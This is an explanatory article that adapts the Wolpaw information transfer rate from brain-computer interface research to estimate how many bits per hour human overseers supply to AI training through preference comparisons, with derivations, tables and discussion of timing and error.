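# Estimating how many bits per hour human overseers can supply to AI training with the Wolpaw information transfer rate

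## Bits, noisy selections and human feedback

The Wolpaw information transfer rate measures how fast a person can communicate through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain activity into commands for a computer. It combines the number of options, the accuracy of the user's choices and the time each choice takes into a single figure, in bits per minute or per hour. Overseers, the people who judge AI outputs for training, also choose from a short list of options, take time over each choice and sometimes choose wrongly. The same formula can therefore estimate how many bits an hour an overseer supplies. No published work appears to use the formula this way, so the bits-per-hour figures for overseers are an extrapolation from BCI practice, even where the accuracies and times behind them come from published measurements.

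### Bits, entropy and noise

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the information in a message, measured in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. Heads on a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit, a result with probability 1/4 carries 2 bits, and a result that was certain beforehand carries none. *Interactive Inference* (2025) uses this definition as the starting point for a theory of how people use computers.

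Now take a biased coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Heads is the expected result and carries only 0.415 bits, while tails carries 2. Weighting each by how often it happens gives 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.811 bits a toss. This average is the coin's entropy, and it measures how uncertain the result is before the toss. For a coin with probability p of heads the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

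It peaks at 1 bit for the fair coin and falls to zero for a coin that always lands the same way.

Suppose next that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and shouts the result across a loud room, and that a listener hears the right word 75% of the time, whether it was "heads" or "tails". The room is a noisy channel because the word shouted changes the probabilities of what the listener hears but doesn't determine it. Before the shout, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss. After hearing "heads", the listener should put the chance of heads at 75%, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average reduction in uncertainty, 0.189 bits, is the mutual information between the toss and the word heard.

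A two-way report that is correct 75% of the time carries less than a fifth of a bit, because nothing marks which reports are wrong. A listener who hears half the shouts perfectly and guesses the rest is also correct 75% of the time. If the listener says which answers were guesses, each shout conveys 0.5 bits on average, compared with 0.189 if the guesses are unmarked. At 90% accuracy a two-way report carries 0.53 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

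### The BCI speller

BCI researchers faced this problem in machines for people who can barely move or speak. In the classic speller, the user looks at a grid of 36 letters and symbols whose rows and columns flash in turn, and silently counts the flashes of the letter they want. Those flashes evoke a recognisable brain response, the P300, and the software infers the letter from the timing of the responses. Each typed letter is one selection, a choice from a fixed set of options. More flashes give the software more evidence but slow the typing.

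In laboratory tests, the experimenters usually know the right letter because they set the word. For instance, the volunteers in *Effects of Feedback Latency on P300-based Brain-computer Interface* (2015) had to spell "beautiful" and "dance". Even fast modern spelling systems make mistakes. In *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface* (2023), eight people typed "faster than ever" without being shown the next letter, and the system's accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%.

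Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare such machines. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, reviewed 72 articles and found that 38 reported only accuracy. Accuracy leaves out time, and it makes devices with few options look better than they are, because blind guessing scores 50% on a two-way choice and under 3% on a 36-way one. Mutual information between the intended and the typed letter corrects for chance, and dividing it by the time per letter accounts for speed. But measuring mutual information directly takes a lot of data. For a 36-letter speller, a full table of intended and typed letters has 1,296 cells, and the P300 studies in the review averaged about 30 selections each. The Wolpaw rate is derived from mutual information but replaces this table with one overall accuracy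 figure, which requires some assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

### How human judgements enter AI training

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people want. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this later stage, Lambert writes that developers use human judges mainly because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

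The most common form of judgement is the comparison, in which an overseer picks the better of two AI outputs. Overseers can also rank several outputs, rate a single one from 1 to 5, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Other feedback has no fixed list of options. In a demonstration, a person writes the ideal answer, and in written criticism, a person explains what is wrong with the model's attempt. These may well be richer, but they are not selections, so a formula that depends on the number of options does not apply to them directly.

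Developers sometimes discard some of the detail they collect. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which overseers compared two responses on an eight-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. A choice among eight options can carry up to 3 bits, but the developers trained only on which response was preferred, which carries at most 1 bit.

Comparisons usually go to a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs the way the overseers would. The standard recipe, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces to a 1952 statistical method by Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

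1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by 1.1 points has about a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The AI then practises on new prompts and learns to produce answers that score highly. A reward model can score millions of answers without further human work, but it learned about these particular overseers' preferences only from their labels.

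It is hard to establish how much of this work people still do in 2026. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels, and computers can often check answers in programming and mathematics. But developers still use human judgement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs for crowd workers. Google (2026) includes human-preference data among the material for training Gemini after its initial stage. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data made with experienced professionals and synthetic data from three earlier GPT models, but gives no amounts. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training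 data.

Payments to contractors give a rough idea of the scale of human feedback work. The start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its reported revenue is roughly consistent with that figure. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relaying a report by The Information, put Mercor's annualized revenue in June at $2 billion, with about two-thirds going to contractors, or about $3.7 million a day. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while copywriting work starts at $45. At those rates, $4 million a day buys between 10,000 and 89,000 hours of work from this one supplier.

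Many of those hours produce something other than comparisons. The $45 figure comes from *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who train AI on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It follows a writer who, with several hundred others, wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took several hours. AI companies pay for such lists because no program can test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can test code. The writer's next project was closer to the older kind of work: grading chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

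### The overseer as a noisy channel

A speller user has a letter in mind, and the machine returns a letter that may or may not match it. When an overseer compares two answers, the target that the feedback is meant to convey is which answer is better after full consideration. The overseer's judgement corresponds to the machine's selection, and the AI in training is the receiver.

| | BCI speller | Overseer making a comparison |
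|---|---|---|
| Message | The letter the user intends | Which answer is better after full consideration |
| Main source of error | The machine's reading of the brain signal | The overseer's judgement |
| Output | One of 36 letters or symbols | One of two labels |
| Receiver | Whoever reads the text | The AI in training |
| Check on errors | The experimenter set the word | Often none |

The last row is where the analogy is weakest. A speller experiment comes with an answer key, and most comparisons don't.

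*Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which six people watched a simulated robot arm learn to reach a goal. Scalp electrodes recorded their brains' reactions to the arm's mistakes, and those reactions served as the training feedback. This worked for four of the six. For the other two, the software distinguished mistakes from non-mistakes with only about 51% accuracy, and the feedback was too noisy to use. If mistakes and non-mistakes are equally common, a signal with 51% accuracy carries about 0.0003 bits per reaction, so one bit takes about 3,500 reactions.

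Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer with a mouse makes 60 comparisons in an hour and gets 75% of them right, with the better answer equally likely to be on either side. The 60 labels take up 60 bits of storage, but each one removes only 0.189 bits of uncertainty about which answer is really better, as the shout across the loud room did. The overseer therefore supplies about 11 bits of information an hour (60 × 0.189).

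That is very slow by BCI standards. The eight people typing "faster than ever" averaged 223 bits a minute, or more than 13,000 an hour. They needed about 1.3 seconds per letter, mostly to move their eyes, and chose each letter from many. Ordinary behaviour is faster still. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister that found about 10 bits a second, or 36,000 an hour, across a wide range of human tasks, including typing. The overseer's rate is low because nearly all of the minute goes on reading and thinking rather than on moving the hands, and the resulting verdict is only a choice between two options.

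### What "reliably" can mean

An overseer can reliably supply 11 bits an hour only in the sense that the figure already allows for error on average. Any single label is still untrustworthy, because about 15 of the 60 are wrong and nobody can tell which.

A developer who wants each answer nearly free of error can ask several people about the same pair and take the majority. If their mistakes are independent, three overseers with 75% accuracy reach the right verdict 84% of the time, and it takes 19 of them to pass 99%. At 60 judgements an hour, that settles about three comparisons, or roughly 3 bits an hour. Voting uses these judgements inefficiently. The channel capacity, meaning the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information with errors as rare as desired, is still 0.189 bits per judgement, so a better scheme could in principle get close to 11 bits an hour. But if overseers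 share a blind spot, their mistakes are not independent, and neither voting nor a better scheme will achieve the calculated rate and accuracy.

Labels can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. According to Lambert, preference data can reflect overseers' bias towards longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, good openings and agreement with their own views. If a group always picks the longer answer, its labels will look reliable, and collecting more votes will only confirm the preference for length. Even a careful label records only that an overseer preferred one answer to another, and both may be false. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) and *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) both derive a lower bound on the error of any system that learns through a limited human channel. In the earlier example, the 11 bits are about the target if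 the 75% is the rate at which overseers pick the answer that is actually better. If it is instead the rate at which they agree with the majority of their colleagues, the bits are about the majority's opinion, and how much they reveal about the better answer remains an open question.

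## How the Wolpaw formula turns accuracy into bits

The 0.189 bits in a two-way choice at 75% accuracy is one value of a formula that works for any number of options. For a selection from N options with accuracy P, the information in bits is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

The Wolpaw rate is B divided by the time one selection takes. The formula is popular largely because N and P are usually easy to obtain. But two machines with the same N and P can make quite different kinds of mistakes, and then the formula gives the wrong value for at least one of them.

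### From Shannon to the BCI laboratories

Shannon published the theory behind the formula in 1948. The engineer John Pierce explained the theory to a wider audience in *An Introduction to Information Theory*, and BCI papers often cite the 1980 edition for the formula. For instance, McFarland, Sarnacki and Wolpaw (2003) took the formula from Pierce in *Brain–computer interface (BCI) operation* to study how the number of targets and trial length affect a cursor task.

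The first measure of bits in brain-computer interface (BCI) research ignored errors. According to Kronegg, Voloshynovskiy and Pun (2004), in *Brain-Computer Interface Model*, Farwell and Donchin credited every selection on their 1988 speller with log₂ N bits, where N is the number of options. For a grid of 36 symbols that is 5.17 bits, while the Wolpaw formula gives 3.42 at 80% accuracy. Kronegg and colleagues trace the first measure that combined speed, accuracy and the number of options to Wolpaw, Ramoser and colleagues (1998), in *EEG-based communication*. EEG records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

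Two reviews then made the formula standard. Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2000) included it in *Brain–Computer Interface Technology*, their report on the field's first international meeting, which 22 research groups attended. Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues (2002) repeated it in *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control*, explaining that most laboratories reported speed or accuracy on their own application, which made it hard to compare results or work out what a user's degree of control might achieve on a different one. The best systems of the time reached about 25 bits a minute by the new measure. Kronegg and colleagues put an ordinary keyboard at 450 to 1,400 bits a minute.

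### The derivation

Let X be the option the user wants and Y the option the machine selects. The mutual information between them is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the user's wish before the selection and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards.

If the user is equally likely to want any of the N options, each has probability 1/N and carries log₂ N bits, so H(X) = log₂ N, which is the first term of the formula.

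Suppose the machine selects the letter K. If it is equally accurate for every letter, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong letters, the probability that the user wanted K is P. The remaining 1 − P is split equally among the other N − 1 letters, so each has probability (1 − P)/(N − 1).

The entropy of this new set of probabilities is the uncertainty that remains. An option with probability p contributes −p log₂ p to the total. The letter K therefore contributes −P log₂ P. Each of the others contributes

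−[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)],

and since there are N − 1 of them, together they contribute −(1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]. Adding the two parts gives

H(X|Y) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)].

Subtracting this from log₂ N turns both minus signs into plus signs and gives the Wolpaw formula. The plus signs are a little misleading because the logarithms are negative. Hochschule Rhein-Waal's *Brain-Computer Interface ITR Calculator* charts each term separately, and the last two terms are below zero at accuracies under 100%.

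The same formula is easier to read in another form:

B = log₂ N − H(P) − (1 − P) log₂(N − 1).

Here H(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. It measures the uncertainty about whether the selection was right. The last term measures the uncertainty about what the user wanted when the selection was wrong, which happens in a fraction 1 − P of cases. In a cursor task with four targets and 65% accuracy, the user's choice of target contains 2 bits. Uncertainty about whether the cursor hit the right target subtracts 0.93 bits, and uncertainty about which of the other three the user wanted subtracts another 0.55 (0.35 × log₂ 3), leaving 0.51 bits. With only two options the last term is zero, because if one is wrong the user must have wanted the other.

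### Bits at different accuracies

The table gives B in bits per selection.

| Accuracy | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 12.5% | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.37 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.63 | 2.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

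Above chance, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds more bits than the last. Both reviews point out that with two options, 90% accuracy gives twice as much information as 80%, and the 2002 review adds that it gives only half as much as 100%. The exact figures are 0.28 bits at 80%, 0.53 at 90% and 1 at 100%. The reviews also treat two options at 90% as equal to four at 65%, which is nearly right (0.53 bits against 0.51).

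In a spelling program for severely paralysed people, for example, users steered a slow brain potential up or down to accept or reject a group of letters, and repeated this until one letter was left. Each two-way selection took 4 seconds. Wolpaw and colleagues report that users with accuracies between 65% and 90% could write between 0.15 and 3 letters a minute. At 15 selections a minute, the formula gives about 1 bit a minute for 65% accuracy and 8 for 90%. If the least accurate users were also the slowest writers, letters per minute rose twentyfold while bits per minute rose eightfold, presumably because the least accurate users spent so much of their time undoing mistakes.

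B is zero when accuracy equals chance, 1/N, because every option is then as likely after the selection as it was before, and the receiver learns nothing. B rises again as accuracy falls below chance. A yes/no machine that is right 10% of the time conveys as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the receiver knows about the fault and reverses every answer. With eight options and 0% accuracy, each selection rules out one option and leaves seven, which is worth 0.19 bits.

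Wolpaw and colleagues draw their curves only from chance upwards, which is sensible because a low score in a short test is more likely to be bad luck than a useful inverted signal. The formula counts luck in either direction as information. If a machine guesses at random in 20 yes/no selections, its measured accuracy will rarely be exactly 50%, and the formula will give an average of about 0.04 bits per selection. A machine would need a true accuracy of about 61% to transmit that much.

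### The conditions and how spellers break them

The derivation needs four conditions:

- The channel is stable and has no memory, so P does not drift and one selection does not depend on earlier ones.
- The user is equally likely to want any option.
- The machine is equally accurate for every option.
- When the machine makes an error, every wrong option is equally likely.

The formula also assumes that the machine always gives an answer, as Kronegg and colleagues note. Some BCIs decline to answer when the brain signal is unclear. An abstention is useful in the same way as a listener's admission that an answer was a guess.

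Wolpaw and colleagues report that the few BCI research programmes with long-term data found marked variations in accuracy over minutes, hours, days, weeks and months. Suppose a two-choice BCI is 90% accurate for half of a session and performs at chance for the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, for which B is 0.12 bits per selection. But a receiver who can tell which half is which gets 0.53 bits per selection in the good half and nothing in the bad one, an average of 0.27 bits.

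Spelling breaks the second condition, because people type E far more often than Z. It also breaks the requirement that selections be independent. After a Q, a reader expects a U and learns little from seeing one. In *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013) measured the effect by recalculating the results of 11 published BCI studies using letter frequencies from a large collection of English text. One speller with 72 options and 91.5% accuracy transmitted 23 bits a minute by the Wolpaw formula. Allowing for the frequencies of single letters reduced this to 15.7, and also allowing for the two preceding letters reduced it to 9.3.

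Errors on a speller follow a pattern too. Speier and colleagues cite an analysis by Townsend's group of the standard grid with flashing rows and columns. In that analysis, 41% of the wrong letters were next to the intended one, another 45% were elsewhere in its row or column, and only 15% came from the rest of the grid. A wrong letter is therefore strong evidence about the right one. When Speier and colleagues added this pattern to their calculation for a speller with 48% accuracy, its rate rose from 7.5 to 11.6 bits a minute. The gain was negligible for accurate spellers, which make few errors, and only a reader or program that knows the pattern can use it.

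### Floor, exact value or neither

Wolpaw and colleagues describe the information transfer rate as a measure of theoretical performance. Whether B is the most a machine could convey depends on which of the conditions hold. The invented examples in this table have the accuracies shown but convey very different amounts of information.

| Example | Accuracy | Wolpaw formula (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
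|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, wanted equally often, each 80% right | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two options, wanted equally often, one always right and the other 60% right | 80% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Four targets, wanted equally often, each confused with only one other | 70% | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| Yes/no answers, each 80% right, with "yes" wanted 90% of the time | 80% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| A switch that the user wants to press in 1% of intervals and that never works | 99% | 0.92 | 0 |

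In the first example all the conditions hold, so B is exactly the mutual information. B is also the channel capacity, the most that any mix of messages could convey per selection. The channel treats every option alike, so sending some options more often than others would only reduce the uncertainty that a selection can remove.

In the second and third examples the user still wants every option equally often, but the errors are uneven, and the formula gives too low a figure. This always happens, for a reason known as Fano's inequality. After a selection, the receiver's remaining uncertainty has two parts. One is whether the selection was right. On average this cannot exceed H(P), and it is smaller if some selections are more trustworthy than others. The other part arises only when the selection was wrong, and concerns which of the remaining N − 1 options the user wanted. This can't exceed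 log₂(N − 1), and it is smaller if the errors cluster on a few options. Therefore

H(X|Y) ≤ H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1).

When the options are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ N. Subtracting each side of the inequality from log₂ N gives mutual information on the left and the Wolpaw formula on the right, and reverses the sign:

I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ N − H(P) − (1 − P) log₂(N − 1) = B.

So with equally likely options and P as the overall accuracy, B is a lower bound on the mutual information.

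In the machine with one perfect option, call the perfectly recognised option A and the other B. The machine selects B 30% of the time, and only when the user wants B, so those selections are always right. It selects A the other 70% of the time, and five out of seven of those selections are right. The receiver gets the extra information by trusting every B completely and giving each A less weight. The formula uses only the overall accuracy of 80%, so it misses this difference. For the four targets, the extra information comes from knowing where the errors go, because a wrong selection leaves one alternative instead of three.

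The guarantee fails when users don't want all the options equally often. If a user wants "yes" 90% of the time, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but the formula assumes 1 bit. Replacing log₂ N with the true starting uncertainty, H(X), restores a valid lower bound, but often a useless one. Here the bound is 0.47 − 0.72 = −0.25 bits, which adds nothing because mutual information can never be negative. The broken switch is an extreme case of unequal demand. Doing nothing is the right response 99% of the time, so the switch is 99% accurate even though it conveys no information.

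Kronegg and colleagues recalculated the results for a real switch close to the broken one, a brain-operated switch developed at the Neil Squire Foundation with an accuracy of 98.9%. The Wolpaw formula gives it 0.91 bits per selection, but its mutual information is only 0.11 bits. For another switch from the same group, the formula gives 0.43 bits and the mutual information is 0.26. Kronegg and colleagues point out that a user who can act at any time is idle most of the time, which lowers the true rate.

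B can therefore underestimate the information conveyed, and Kronegg and colleagues mainly found that it did so for spellers with many options. In their simulations, the options lay along a line and the machine mostly confused neighbours. A speller with 36 options and 80% accuracy then conveyed 3.78 bits, compared with 3.42 by the formula. They concluded that researchers should stop using the Wolpaw formula because it makes systems with many options look worse than they are. In the same simulations, B was too high by less than 0.1 bits for three or four equally likely options. Fano's inequality rules out such an overestimate if P is the overall accuracy, so their model probably set P to the accuracy of the best-recognised option.

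A year later, the same team used the formula itself (Kronegg, Voloshynovskiy and Pun, 2005). They acknowledged that its assumptions do not always hold in practice, but their new experiment had at most four options, and they relied on their earlier finding that the formula stays very close to the mutual information for up to about five.

### Other measures

The most direct remedy is to calculate mutual information from the full table of intended and selected options. BCI papers sometimes call the result Nykopp's bit rate, after a 2001 thesis from Helsinki. Nykopp also adjusted the frequencies of the options to maximize the information conveyed. Kronegg and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues advise against that step because, in practice, the application and the user's needs determine how often each option comes up.

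The full table accounts for unequal options, uneven accuracy and patterned errors, but few tests are long enough to fill it. Thompson and colleagues printed such a table for a test that included 15 minutes of use, and most of it was empty. A sparse table can make a system appear to convey far more information than it does. Suppose a 36-letter speller chooses letters at random, and a user attempts 30 different letters once each. Because each letter is attempted only once, each appears to lead reliably to one output. Mutual information calculated directly from those counts averages about 4.2 bits per selection, even though the speller conveys no information. With one or two letters right by chance, the Wolpaw formula gives nearly zero.

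Thompson and colleagues therefore keep the formula. They argue that when data are scarce, poor estimates of each option's accuracy can do more harm than assuming the same accuracy for all of them. They recommend the full calculation when a researcher expects substantial bias or has deliberately introduced it, and the Wolpaw formula otherwise. If there are enough data to show a significant difference in accuracy between options, they prefer mutual information.

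Other measures, such as the practical bit rate, are based on how people use a speller. A user who wants correct text has to delete each wrong letter and try again, and either step can fail too. Each correct selection moves the user one step forward and each error moves them one step back, so the average progress per selection is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. The practical bit rate multiplies this by log₂ N and divides by the time per selection. For a speller with 36 options, the Wolpaw rate and the practical bit rate compare as follows, in bits per selection.

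| Accuracy | Wolpaw formula | Practical bit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| 95% | 4.63 | 4.65 |

At 50% accuracy the user deletes letters as fast as they type them and makes no net progress. Each selection still contains 1.61 bits, but extracting them would take a better correction method than the backspace key. At 95% the practical bit rate is slightly higher than the Wolpaw rate, which should be impossible if the Wolpaw conditions hold. This happens because the practical bit rate counts the backspace as one of the 36 symbols the user might want to write. With 35 usable symbols it is 4.62 bits per selection.

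The BCI-Utility metric is more general. It divides the expected benefit of a selection by the expected time it takes, and the researcher decides what counts as a benefit. For example, selecting a predicted word can count as several letters, and a selection that only narrows down the alphabet can count as a fraction of one. For a plain speller with a backspace, the metric reduces to the practical bit rate. Thompson and colleagues tested it with 22 people, nine of whom had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The participants copied 23-character sentences and corrected every error. Across 75 completed sentences, the metric matched the actual speed of finished text in all but two, where the user had typed several more letters before noticing a mistake. The Wolpaw rate, converted to characters per minute, overestimated this speed, particularly for the less accurate users.

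The choice of measure can reverse a result. Speier and colleagues judged that it could have changed the conclusions of six of their 11 studies. In one, 24 people used a speller with and without word prediction. Prediction lowered their accuracy from 90% to 85% and their Wolpaw rate from 19.3 to 17.9 bits a minute, but it raised their output from 3.1 to 5.3 finished characters a minute. In another study, a grid of nine symbols scored slightly higher than a grid of 36, although nine letters are not enough to spell most English words.

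Speier and colleagues also describe a paradox that arises when users correct their errors. A person who types ten letters in ten minutes on a 36-option speller without a mistake transmits 5.17 bits a minute. Someone who makes two mistakes, deletes them and still finishes the same text in ten minutes has made 14 selections, 12 of them correct. The Wolpaw formula gives this second person a higher rate, 5.38 bits a minute, because it counts each deletion as transmitted information.

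Thompson (2014) observes that laboratories sometimes report figures that cannot be compared, even when they use the same metric on the same task, because they make different assumptions when calculating its parameters. For example, the rate looks higher if a laboratory leaves the pause between selections out of the time per selection.

### How errors in P carry over

Even where the conditions hold, B is only as good as the estimate of P. The slope of the formula shows how much B changes for a small change in accuracy:

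dB/dP = log₂[P(N − 1)/(1 − P)].

With two options and 70% accuracy, the slope is 1.22, so an error of 0.05 in P shifts B by about 0.06 bits, roughly half of its value of 0.12. Because the curve bends, the shift is somewhat larger upward than downward. B is 0.19 if the true accuracy is 75% and 0.07 if it is 65%. With 36 options and 80% accuracy, the same error shifts B by about 0.36 bits, but B is 3.42, so the shift is only about a tenth of its value.

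Two-way choices are fragile because their information near chance depends on the square of the accuracy above 50%. For two options,

B ≈ 2.9 × (P − 0.5)².

Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% doubles the margin over guessing and quadruples the information, from 0.007 to 0.029 bits. So if P is really 55% and a researcher measures 60%, the estimate of B will be four times the true value.

Errors of this size are normal in short tests. Under the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy is the measured value plus or minus about 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n), where n is the number of trials. With two options and a measured accuracy of 70%, it takes about 320 trials to narrow the interval to between 65% and 75%. Over that interval, B still ranges from 0.07 to 0.19, a nearly threefold difference. Estimating B to within 10% would take roughly 8,600 trials.

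The P300 studies that Thompson and colleagues reviewed averaged about 30 selections. With 30 selections and 70% correct on a two-way choice, the interval for accuracy runs from about 54% to 86%, which puts B between less than 0.01 and 0.43 bits. The relative uncertainty is smaller for a 36-option speller with the same number of selections. If it gets 80% right, B lies between about 2.5 and 4.6 bits, a range of less than a factor of two.

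Averaging accuracy across people introduces a separate error. Suppose one user of a two-way BCI is always right and another is right 60% of the time. Their average accuracy is 80%, and the formula converts that to 0.28 bits per selection. But the first user supplies 1 bit per selection and the second 0.03, so the true average is 0.51. Because the curve bends upwards, using average accuracy underestimates the bits per selection whenever users differ in accuracy and the receiver knows whose selections are whose. Calculating B for each user and then averaging avoids this error, but each estimate of P is then based on fewer trials.

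## How long a human judgement takes

The Wolpaw rate also depends on T, the time one selection takes. For an overseer comparing two answers, T includes reading the prompt and both answers, checking facts or running code, deciding, recording the decision and waiting for the next item. For a rate per paid hour, T also includes a share of the overseer's breaks.

Recording a decision can take several steps. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators comparing the model with its rivals first scored each answer from 1 to 5. They could then tick common faults, and finally they said which answer they preferred and by how much. Even if a developer trains on the final preference alone, the time taken to collect it includes the earlier steps.

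Moving the hand takes up little of the time a judgement needs. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people point with a mouse at about 5 to 6 bits a second, where the bits measure how small and distant a target is. By the usual formula, a button 2 cm wide and 14 cm away has a difficulty of 3 bits, so reaching it takes about 0.6 seconds. People using the brain-computer interface (BCI) in the same study pointed at about 0.4 bits a second and would need 7 or 8 seconds. Even that is short compared with the reading. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people choosing the better of two long answers about a document, and each choice took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes.

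### Time missing from the clock

A speller user has to find the next letter before the machine can start reading the brain signal. In *Comparison of Modern Highly Interactive Flicker-Free Steady State Motion Visual Evoked Potentials*, users chose among four targets. The machine needed at least 1 second of brain signal, and the researchers allowed 2 seconds for moving the eyes. Perfect accuracy would therefore give at most 2 bits every 3 seconds, or 40 bits a minute. If T, the time per selection, left out the eye movement, the calculated rate would rise to 120 bits a minute, although the user would be selecting no faster.

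Studies of spellers often allow between 0.3 and 1 second between selections, according to *Code-modulated visual evoked potentials using fast stimulus presentation and spatiotemporal beamformer decoding*, which allowed 0.5 seconds. This allowance affects the bit rate more as spellers get faster. An error-free speller with 32 options that needs 1 second of brain signal per selection supplies 231 bits a minute with an allowance of 0.3 seconds and 150 with an allowance of 1 second. *Exploring Combinations of Different Color and Facial Expression Stimuli for Gaze-Independent BCIs* reports both a rate that excludes the 4 seconds between selections and a practical bit rate that includes them.

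The equivalent mistake with overseers would be to start timing them only after they have finished reading. Breaks are a subtler problem. CH-Wang and colleagues discarded unusually long times to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions. Doing so gives a better estimate of how long judging takes, but an employer pays for some of the discarded minutes, and some may have been spent on difficult items. In the cursor experiments of McFarland and colleagues, each session had eight 3-minute runs with 1-minute breaks between them. Counting the breaks would lower the bit rate over the session by about 23%.

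### The most accurate pace and the fastest

McFarland and colleagues also tested how much time to allow for each selection. Seven experienced users used their brain signals to steer a cursor up or down toward one of four targets as it crossed the screen at a steady speed. The crossing took 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds. Each trial also included a fixed 3.5 seconds, made up of 1 second to see the target, 1.5 seconds of feedback and a 1-second pause.

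Accuracy rose with crossing time up to 4 seconds, because a longer crossing gave the computer more brain signal to average, but the bit rate peaked at 3 seconds. In the table, the bits per minute are averages of the seven users' published rates, and the bits per trial and the last column are calculated from those averages.

| Crossing time | Whole trial | Bits per trial | Bits per minute | Bits per minute, counting only the crossing |
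|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.5 s | 0.19 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 s | 5.5 s | 0.71 | 7.7 | 21.3 |
| 3 s | 6.5 s | 0.93 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| 4 s | 7.5 s | 1.06 | 8.5 | 15.9 |

Going from 3 to 4 seconds added 14% to the bits per trial but 15% to the length of the trial, so the rate fell very slightly. Returns diminished partly because users had less moment-to-moment control over their brain signals in longer trials. The best pace was 2 seconds for two users, 3 seconds for three and 4 seconds for two.

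The last column shows that counting only the crossing in T would more than double the best rate and also make 2 seconds wrongly look like the best pace.

Spending more time on each selection raises the bit rate as long as the bits per selection grow by a larger percentage than T. Past that point, accuracy may keep improving while the bit rate falls, so the most accurate pace is generally slower than the pace with the highest bit rate.

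Overseers have to do a lot of reading before they can decide, which makes it more worthwhile to take extra time over the decision. Suppose an overseer spends 419 seconds on a comparison and is right 75% of the time. Another 30 seconds of checking adds 7% to the time per comparison, T, but still increases the bits per hour if accuracy rises to 76%. Rushing the final decision saves very little time. Skimming the answers saves much more, but reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the material.

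### The limit of 10 bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) bases its estimate of about 10 bits a second on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

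Slow fingers might explain the typist's limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at almost 12 bits a second. Other estimates in the survey are about 5 bits a second for pressing the right button in response to a signal, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 bits a second is therefore a rough order of magnitude, and some activities exceed it several times.

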